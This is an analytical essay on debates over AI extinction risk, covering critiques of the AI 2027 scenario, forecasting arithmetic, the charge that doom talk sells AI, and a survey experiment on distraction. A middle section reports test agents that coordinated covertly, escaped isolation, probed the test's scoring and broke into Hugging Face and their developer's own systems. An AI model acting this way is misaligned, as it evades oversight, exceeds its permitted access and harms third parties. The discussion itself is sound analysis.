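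*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over their societies even if no AI seeks power. Economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles more cheaply, the people in charge have less reason to listen to everyone else. Companies and countries that hold back from using AI this way lose to competitors. Also in 2025, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished a sudden catastrophe caused by superintelligence from one that accumulates through smaller harms, each of which weakens society's ability to cope with the next.

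An obvious objection is that people with trustworthy AI assistants could ask them for help in protecting their interests. Kulveit's group would reply that individuals might see the problem and still be unable to change it, just as a shopkeeper can foresee a town's decline without being able to stop it. A reader could accept every step of the paper without believing that AI would kill anybody, which makes it easier to agree with than the paperclip story but less likely to persuade someone that extinction is a serious possibility.

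There is little evidence on whether these versions have persuaded more people. The views of Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is joining Harvard's Kennedy School, are consistent with the hope that they might. According to Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Casper worries relatively little about a rogue superintelligence, expects gradual disempowerment and favours a pause in AI development. But he is a specialist who has thought about the subject for years, so he is a poor guide to how a general reader would react.

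In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that the coffee robot and the paperclip machine both illustrate. This hints that the paperclip story may not have taught its lesson well, though people can understand an idea without knowing its name. A better test would give one group of readers the paperclip story, a second group Christiano's essay and a third a plain statement of the argument, then ask each group what the argument claims and whether it is convincing. Asking both questions would distinguish readers who reject the argument from those who reject a misreading of it.

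### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with OpenAI's permission and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to the journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company did not notice until Hugging Face told it.

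Singal called the attack a clear, lower-stakes example of the paperclip story, because the agents pursued a task single-mindedly and ignored the law. METR's findings complicate this a little, since the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. In a message written as a file name, one agent told another to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath", a gaming term for a character's permanent death. Singal took this as evidence of self-sacrifice. The message fits Russell's argument surprisingly well, because his robot values staying on only as a means to an end and would let itself be switched off if that got the coffee delivered. It also fits Boudry's, because a model trained on a lot of human writing could produce such a line without having any attitude to its own survival.

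The attack weakens Pinker's case in two places. In 2018 he noted that no program had made a move towards taking over the laboratory, and he trusted engineers to test their systems before giving them power, but these agents escaped during a test. They were also capable enough to attack a well-known technology company yet did something their makers plainly did not want, so that combination is no longer absurd on its face.

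In the same open letter, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated language models and had not expected companies to release products so recklessly. He now takes cyberattacks, bioterrorism and poorly restrained agents seriously, but he thinks careful engineering, independent oversight and human control will do more to counter them than stories of doom. Korman (2026) made a similar argument in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* after an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Medicare, part of the American public health insurance system. He thought the danger was mundane and that the laboratories' fixation on a future machine god was making it worse.

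The public also became more worried, though it is unclear how much the attack contributed. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could destroy humanity, and his warning spread far more widely than earlier ones like it. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists the attack, a recent mathematical breakthrough by an AI, and the general improvement in the technology as possible reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named the attack as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down.

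The attack is much weaker evidence for the rest of the paperclip story. The agents were working on a limited task, and METR did not report that they were gathering resources for some larger purpose, although OpenAI restricted what METR's investigators could examine. About 500 of the agents did not join in, which is hard to reconcile with identical machines pursuing one fixed goal, unless those agents never saw the messages. A system would match the story more closely if it kept pursuing the same unwanted goal from one task to the next and resisted when its developers discovered the goal and tried to retrain it.

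## The charge that AI 2027 is fiction presented as a forecast

*AI 2027* came with graphs, research appendices and a dashboard of statistics that changed as the reader scrolled. In a launch post, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland called themselves "highly uncertain" but hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" closely enough to help people prepare. Scott Alexander gave readers a reason to take the scenario seriously as prediction, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the date on Kokotajlo's 2021 post could take that post for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. The team offered both a story and a forecast, and critics said it relied on the story to persuade readers when the forecast should have done so.

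### Marcus on the thriller

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models are less capable than their makers claim. In spring 2025, he called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He enjoyed it as fiction and thought Netflix should buy it. With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he looked for places where storytelling had replaced explanation.

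He found one in the account of how the AI systems improve. Data centres full of Agent-2 copies produce synthetic training data, meaning examples that a model generates for training models, and Agent-2 gets smarter every day. Marcus replied that this works for mathematics and coding, where a developer can check the answers, but that nobody can check an invented answer about what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones. He found another in the switch from technology to politics. Just when a reader might ask how anyone built Agent-3, the president receives a briefing on it, and the scenario gives the officials' belief in the machine instead of an explanation.

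Marcus thought more highly of the team's appendix on when AI would code better than any human. But he noticed that only one of its three forecasts put the chance of this happening by 2027 as high as 50 per cent, a doubt missing from the main text.

Marcus then supposed that the story needed eight unlikely things to happen on time, each with a 5 per cent chance and none affecting the others. The chance of all eight would be 0.05 to the eighth power, or about four in a hundred billion. He said an asteroid was far more likely to hit him.

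The calculation depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent. If each step had an 80 per cent chance, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 17 per cent. The steps also affect each other, since an AI that greatly speeds up research makes the next breakthrough more likely. The result applies only to this exact story, and extinction could happen by many other routes. Marcus was right that a long sequence of events is less likely than any single step in it, and that the team should have put a probability on each step.

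He welcomed the team's aim of shaking people out of passivity, but thought the scenario would speed up the race it warned about. It might help AI companies raise money, and its plot of Chinese spies and shrinking leads would encourage hawks in both countries to spend more. He complained that it never considered working with China. The team's later *AI 2040: Plan A* came closer to his view by including an American-Chinese deal.

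### A curve that reaches infinity

Other critics examined the mathematics behind the date. The team started from the time horizon, a measure METR's evaluators use for the longest task an AI can complete with a given reliability, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Horizons had been doubling every few months, and the team extended the trend until AI could do the work of the best programmers.

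Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* summarises the best-known critique, by a writer who calls himself titotal. One version of the team's model assumed that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Titotal objected that the team had neither justified the 10 per cent figure nor treated it as uncertain.

Suppose an AI can manage one-hour tasks, and the length of task it can manage takes 4.5 months to double for the first time. If every later doubling also took 4.5 months, the AI would need eleven doublings, or about 50 months, to reach tasks of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the same eleven take about 31 months. In that case, all possible doublings together take 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, at which point the length of task becomes infinite.

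The starting point hardly matters either. An AI that could manage only one-minute tasks would need six more doublings, which would add 27 months on the steady trend but fewer than seven on the shrinking one. A forecaster who uses the shrinking trend has therefore largely set the date before considering how good today's systems are.

The team bent the curve because people who can handle year-long projects can usually handle longer ones too, so an AI that matched them would have no fixed upper limit. This does not show how sharply the curve bends or when. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that the method had "huge weaknesses". They wrote that people disagreed strongly about the bend, which led to vastly different predictions, and that nobody knew what horizon would mean coding was fully automated. They added two other methods, one based on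 how much AI speeds up programmers and one on company revenue.

The British physicist and Nobel laureate P. M. S. Blackett had made a similar objection to the nuclear strategists. During the Second World War he had helped to found operational research, which applies scientific methods to military problems. His group found from the records of Atlantic convoys that large ones lost a smaller share of their ships, which persuaded the Admiralty to use larger convoys. In "Critique of Some Contemporary Defence Thinking", published in the magazine *Encounter* in April 1961, he questioned the strategists' assumptions rather than their morals. Wartime analysts could study real battles and soon see whether their advice worked, but Kahn and his colleagues, with no nuclear war to study, had to assume how many missiles would work, how accurately they would land and how well an attacker could time them.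 Blackett thought that they had made a successful surprise attack look too easy, and that the balance between the two sides was steadier than they claimed.

Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND analyst best known for warning of such an attack, answered in *Foreign Affairs* in 1963 that distinction in physics gave nobody special authority on strategy. That was fair, but Blackett's point did not rest on his standing as a physicist. Rudolf Peierls, Philip Green and Anatol Rapoport had similar doubts about numbers that were not based on any record. The AI forecasters have one advantage over Kahn, because they can compare their curve with new measurements every few months.

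### Attackers who improve and defenders who don't

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the plot. Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik’s Response to AI 2027* (2025) so that he could comment on it.

In the race ending, AI has cured most diseases by the end of the 2020s, yet the engineered germs still kill almost everybody. Buterin thought that a civilisation able to cure most diseases could protect itself by filtering the air in buildings, detecting new germs early and designing treatments within days. Similarly, an AI that is superb at breaking into computers should be superb at finding and fixing their weaknesses. In the story, the attacker gets every advance while the defenders stay about where they are now. Buterin wanted governments to spread defensive technology and capable AI widely, so that no single system would be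 so far ahead.

The scenario contains a partial answer. By 2030 people have handed their factories, armies and medicine to the AI that attacks them, and air filters offer little protection if the attacker controls them. Defence also takes longer to build than a weapon, since people have to fit filters in millions of buildings while the attacker chooses when to strike. But this answer works only if almost nobody, in any country, kept a defence of their own. *AI 2027* says little about why they wouldn't, and this seems to be the weakest part of its ending.

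### The most likely year and the median

The team mainly defended its dates by saying that 2027 had been its most likely year, not its median.

Suppose a technology needs three breakthroughs, one after another. Each takes one year with a probability of 50 per cent, two years with 30 per cent, and four years with 20 per cent. The chances for the total are:

| Total time | Chance |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.5% |
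| 4 years | 22.5% |
| 5 years | 13.5% |
| 6 years | 17.7% |
| 7 years | 18.0% |
| 8 years or more | 15.8% |

The most likely total is four years, but the median is six, because the chance that the technology arrives within five years is only 48.5 per cent. Someone who said "probably four years" and someone who said "about six" could therefore hold the same beliefs.

A storyteller who asks at each step what is most likely to happen next will instead give each breakthrough one year and write a three-year story, which has a one-in-eight chance of coming true. Kokotajlo's team wrote its scenario in roughly this way, period by period. In April 2025, the commentary on MIRI's website, which gives one researcher's opinion and not the institute's, compared the method to planning a building project by assuming that every stage will go normally. It called the result "unrealistically smooth", because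 real life would bring surprises such as a war over Taiwan, a scandal or new tariffs on chips. Such surprises can delay AI by more than they can speed it up. Adding one to the story would make it more lifelike, but that particular event probably wouldn't happen.

The MIRI researcher predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast and blame its writers, and wished the writers had warned of this more prominently than in a footnote. The backlash came later in 2025, when Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo now expected human-level AI after 2030, and that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct common misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

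The team had never said that the technology would definitely arrive in 2027, so "postponed" was the wrong word, but its forecasts had moved later during 2025. Critics quoted by Future Scouting also noticed that the team had first called the scenario roughly its median guess, and had later described it as a fast case that it could not rule out. Readers had some excuse for taking the title at face value, though Alexander's own estimates were much more cautious. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he gave a 25 per cent chance that AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2034.

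Some sceptics put less weight on the dates than Marcus did. In *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), the blogger at The NESS considered the story an unlikely "sci-fi worst-case scenario" but called his objection to its timeline "a small criticism". He asked whether adding twenty years would make anyone feel much better. It would help a good deal, as he partly accepted, because people could use the time to look for safeguards.

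### Pinker and Alexander

In an open letter in September 2026, Steven Pinker answered Alexander's challenge on X, which had money at stake. Alexander replied with his own letter, joking that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbade a duel. He said he would have enjoyed reading Pinker's sentences aloud and asking "Really? Really?" after each one.

He then defended the scenario's assumption that AI will keep getting more intelligent until it surpasses people. Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines, since any system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answered that GPT-6 was better than GPT-2 at everything. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one underlying factor explained about 80 per cent of the differences in AI systems' test scores. He also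 recalled a 2017 spoof paper, which argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human because "large" might mean tall, heavy or wide, even though a cruise ship is clearly larger than a human.

Alexander pointed out that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and that each new generation of models had then improved. This is good evidence against anyone who expects progress to stop at the present level. It doesn't show when progress will slow, which Alexander agreed it eventually would, or that models with good test scores are equally good at long, untidy work. It also doesn't make the scenario's plot more likely, so someone could accept all of this part of the letter and still think the committee vote and the drones were invented.

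Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), published in *Quillette* on 23 November, criticizes the plot of AI 2027. Its first part uses Alexander's "Really? Really?" as a heading and quotes the extinction passage from the race ending, including the germs and drones. The title comes from Tom Lehrer's cheerful song about nuclear war, written in 1959, the year of Kahn's Princeton lectures. Pinker adds that Alexander had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, which made it likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

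The quotation makes the forecast sound ridiculous, which is only weak evidence that it is wrong. A summary of how the First World War began would have sounded contrived in 1913. Pinker also introduced 2027 as the date of the forecast doomsday, when it was the date for the arrival of human-level AI. The characters in the story die in 2030. He did acknowledge that 2027 was only the team's most likely year and that its medians were "somewhat longer". His stronger point was that the team had called the story a forecast, and that one of its writers gave extinction a probability high enough to alarm anybody. People who make such claims should expect readers to ask for more than a well-told story.

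### How the predictions have fared

The team graded itself in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. Some of the results were:

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
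| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over its nearest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

A simple average of all 15 predictions gave 75 per cent, but the team preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. It later raised its overall estimate to about 75 per cent. It also admitted that a graph published with the scenario contained an error. METR's measurements almost exactly matched the trajectory the team had meant to show, but ran at only two-thirds of the pace on the published graph.

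The team judged that most of its qualitative predictions had held up. AI assistants could order a meal or book a trip, but few people used them, and coding agents were popular but unreliable. The team had also expected no more incidents as bad as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening users. It conceded that "MechaHitler", the name Elon Musk's chatbot Grok gave itself in 2025, might count against that prediction.

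Others judged much the same facts differently. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review on LessWrong, called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" because everything due by August had essentially happened by the end of September. The scenario had appeared only in April, however, so a month's delay was a fifth or more of the period. A critic at Second Thoughts thought the 65 per cent figure was too generous to the team because it relied on things like test scores and data centre construction. The story depends on AI speeding up AI research, and by the team's own estimate that speed-up was only 17 per cent of what it had predicted. One of the scenario's writers replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, and that revenue does reflect real-world usefulness.

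The team's forecasts also shifted. Its December 2025 model gave May 2031 as a typical date for fully automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) welcomed the more realistic treatment of power shortages and chip supply, having found the original scenario close to fortune-telling. By April 2026 the dates were moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because a new Claude model had impressed him.

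AI's effect on the speed of research, the measure that had lagged furthest behind the story, then appeared to move ahead of it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company was making progress roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR was right, AI was speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the story. They now all expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also worries about superintelligence, put the chance below 50 per cent in *Quickly, There's No Time* and feared that people were overreacting.

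A measure that goes from 17 per cent of the prediction to five months ahead of it within a year has either changed very fast or is very hard to estimate. METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot narrow that range. METR also needs the company's permission to examine the evidence.

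*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their own companies. It argued that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time had grown far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. Naam attributed the difference to tests that a computer can mark automatically, which leave out the messiness of real work. METR had also judged Anthropic's pace by scores on well-specified tests, so his criticism applies to METR's report too. But he had little data from Anthropic, where the speed-up was supposed to be happening.

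The team forecast revenue well, and it described how AI agents would behave in 2025 better than most people would have. But these predictions were the nearest in time and the least disputed. The story's main events do not begin until 2027, so at the end of 2026 nobody could yet check the parts that Marcus, Buterin and Pinker had found hardest to believe.

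## The charge that talk of extinction sells AI and hides its present harms

Gary Marcus suspected that *AI 2027* might help AI companies raise money. Many more writers took up this suspicion in the autumn of 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the heads of the largest laboratories called for a slowdown. They made two complaints, often in the same article. The sales-pitch argument is that warnings of extinction advertise the product's power, or help the companies that issue them get favourable rules. The distraction argument is that the warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as fraud, job losses and deepfakes.

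Either half of the charge could be true without the other. A warning might attract investors while leaving the public just as angry about deepfakes, or it might crowd out other news and drive away the company's customers.

### Extinction as advertising

Coxon had written that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, answered in Fortune that it could be "both alarmist and advertising" (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). He accepted that the risks might be real. But he argued that companies spending vast sums on AI have to persuade investors that they are building the most powerful technology in history, and that saying it could end civilisation makes it sound powerful. He thought the warnings were therefore part of the sale, "intentional or not".

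Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had made a similar point to the BBC in the spring. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her calling the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

Serazio's argument is about the effect of the warnings, so evidence that executives are sincere does not refute it. But he would have to show that some customers or investors value a company more because it warns of extinction, and his own research offers little evidence of this. He studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials sell convenience, showing people who let AI organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. Businesses also have a reason not to buy a product that its makers say they may be unable to control.

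The argument is more plausible for investors, who are buying a share of future profits. A technology that could do most human work would be worth a great deal to its owners if they survived it. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of investors the same description of a company, adding an extinction warning from its chief executive for one group, and asking both what they would pay for the shares.

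Two Republican senators who want the AI industry to succeed think the warnings are bad marketing. John Curtis told Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that AI leaders were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to persuade the public of the technology's value. Bernie Moreno complained in a letter to Dario Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". But both senators were thinking of voters, and a warning that repels voters might still impress investors.

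### Fear as a way to shape the rules

Some officials make a harsher charge, that companies frighten governments on purpose. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the agency that supervises it, but Sacks means that large companies ask for rules that they can afford and small rivals can't.

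He repeated the charge after Amodei called for binding federal law at the end of November 2026. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, he described the cost of complying as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He is right that large developers can absorb such costs more easily. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If audits and risk assessments cost a developer $20 million a year, they would take about 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for a full year at that rate, and two-thirds of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $30 million.

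That matters only if the rules apply to the start-up. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Sacks worries about the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. Safety advocates reply that people can download such models and remove their safeguards, which is a reason for the regulation Sacks fears.

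Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan tribute to Sacks, quotes him comparing pre-release testing to the queue at an American driving-licence office. Anthropic would have to wait in that queue too, so it would benefit only if its rivals waited longer or the delay hurt them more. The article also quotes him conceding that loss of control and mass unemployment are "legitimate things to worry about", though he objected that companies had exaggerated them far beyond the evidence.

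In a hostile opinion column, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Charles Wilcox (2026) thought Anthropic's real target was open-weight AI, models that developers publish for anyone to run and modify. Anthropic keeps its models private and sells access to them, so rules that made publishing a model difficult would help its business. But a company that truly feared misuse would also worry about open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once it is published.

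Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a rebuttal, and the investor Reid Hoffman praised Anthropic as "one of the good guys". Neither Hoffman nor Sacks is neutral. Fortune (2025) noted that Hoffman's firm had invested in Anthropic, and Sacks is a venture capitalist, a profession that owns shares in the kind of start-up the rules might burden.

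Critics on the left often expect talk of extinction to hinder regulation. Arc Digital, introducing an essay on AI, calls apocalyptic fantasies "a useful distraction" for anyone who opposes regulating the technology by proven methods. Sacks thinks the same talk is meant to bring about regulation. Both could be right if a company wanted national rules about distant catastrophes and hoped to escape state rules about present harms.

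Anthropic gave some support to that reading in October 2026, when it proposed a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws and defined a catastrophic incident as one causing at least fifty deaths. Curi reports that a senior Anthropic official later backed away from parts of the bill, and that the company says it opposes overriding state laws unless rigorous federal rules replace them. The death threshold is weak evidence of bad faith, since California and other states already use similar definitions. The clause on state laws is better evidence, though how much it matters depends on which laws it would have overridden.

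### What the companies' conduct can show about motive

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to consider mandatory audits, outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government authority to block the training or release of a model. He confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

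The delay is the best evidence that Anthropic's worry is more than talk. In early 2026 the company took in about $90 million a day, and it may lose customers to a rival if it releases a model weeks late. But a company might also delay a model because it needs to fix its security, is short of computing power, or knows regulators are watching. The Federal Trade Commission was already looking into Anthropic and OpenAI.

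Support for regulation is weaker evidence of motive, because a frightened company and a calculating one would both ask for a law that binds everybody. The frightened company would want one because its competitors would carry on if it stopped alone. The details of the proposals are better evidence. Amodei suggested that companies should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. This would slow down the leading laboratories, including his own, and hardly affect a start-up that adapts small models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before going further. Such limits would give slower companies time to catch up, although having to prove safety would favour those that can afford large safety teams.

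Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 shows that the warnings did not frighten investors away. The company sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the prospectus warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers fill prospectuses with risks so that investors cannot later claim the company misled them, which makes the warning poor evidence of what the executives believe.

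The sale isn't proof that the warnings attracted anyone either, because investors also saw revenue fourteen times as high as a year earlier. AI stocks fell during the alarm of September, the opposite of what an advertisement should achieve, though share prices move for many reasons. Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion. They gained from a high price, but we can't tell from that whether talk of extinction raised or lowered it.

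### The harms already happening

Natasha Lennard wrote in The Intercept that talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" (*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, 2026). She thought it didn't matter whether tech executives believed what they said. She found the timing of their warnings suspicious, because they came as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. The timing also has a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July.

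The argument is older than this dispute. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The philosophical article *Big bang, low bar* examines that editorial.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thought many of the people giving the warnings were sincere. He reported the view of Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, that their claims may create a smokescreen, intentionally or not. Ball wanted urgent laws on fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright and political deepfakes.

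He also argued that apocalyptic language hides who is responsible. Journalists wrote that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", as if it were a criminal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that the company had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She added that the operators could have turned the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

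Ball and Mitchell are right that this was a failure by a company, and that a court or regulator should treat it as one. But the operators were not paying attention, and OpenAI learned of the break-in from its victim, so someone who fears more capable systems could accept Mitchell's account and be more worried afterwards. The attack was both a present harm and evidence about future ones, so it is hard to say which of the two a newspaper story about it neglects.

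### An experiment on distraction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings distract individual readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three preregistered online survey experiments, for which they recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

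One group in each study read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the responses. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

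The extinction headlines changed the average ratings as follows:

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. In May, people who had read the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would be expected to pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, the May result narrowly missed significance, and the larger June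 study did not repeat it. Only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 below them passed the adjusted test. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

Hoes announced on social media that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, whose writer takes extinction seriously, finds the phrase obnoxious but welcomes the result, arguing that one worry about AI usually adds to another. The February figure for immediate harm fits that view. It could also mean that any alarming news about AI makes people warier of it. The study cannot rule this out because the control group read nothing.

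The article's title is firmer than its findings, which it summarises as no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Participants read a few headlines once and answered within the same survey, whereas the critics complain about months of coverage. Headlines are also much less absorbing than a long story such as *AI 2027*. And respondents can rate both kinds of harm highly, while editors have limited front-page space and committees have limited time for hearings.

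Some support for the finding comes from people who want the public to be more worried. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy organisations, concluded from their message tests that harms to jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more than extinction does. They also wrote that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. If so, talk of extinction does not hold the public's attention well enough to distract it from much else.

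### News coverage and legislation

The distraction argument may still be true of institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, discusses the Zurich result alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". The review concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

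Measuring coverage would not by itself show whether talk of extinction hides present harms. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI a week, six of them about present harms, and after a wave of extinction warnings it runs thirty, nine of them about present harms. The number of stories about present harms has risen by half, but their share has fallen from 60 to 30 per cent. Critics of the warnings would cite the share, while defenders would cite the number. To decide which measure matters, researchers would need to know whether readers and officials respond to the amount of coverage that present harms receive or to its share of the total.

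Legislation is a stricter test, because a bill either passes or fails. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* says that the panic of 2026 produced little legislative action of any kind, and blames lawmakers' fear of falling behind China. That fear would explain the lack of laws on fraud and deepfakes even if talk of extinction distracted no one. But some lawmakers told Curi that warnings of catastrophe made an already complicated debate much harder, which could also delay a bill about deepfakes. A proper study would follow bills on present harms through several legislatures and check whether they moved more slowly where extinction took up more of the hearings.

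### Who counts as an expert

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October, Ball argued that the AI industry had been "permitted to set the terms of debate" and that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He quoted Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". He had gone further in his earlier article, saying that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

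This combines doubts about insiders' competence with doubts about their interests. An engineer at Anthropic may know better than anyone how its latest model behaves in tests, but that does not qualify her to predict how governments would respond to a dangerous system, or how hard it would be to make a biological weapon that kills everyone. Ball noticed that when CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, which any newspaper reader could have done. When insiders have private knowledge, it is useful for them to publish it in a form that others can check.

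Self-interest is harder to judge, because an employee with shares has reason both to exaggerate what the product can do and to play down dangers that might lead a government to shut the company down. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He has less of a commercial stake than a chief executive, but his estimate of the danger could still be wrong.

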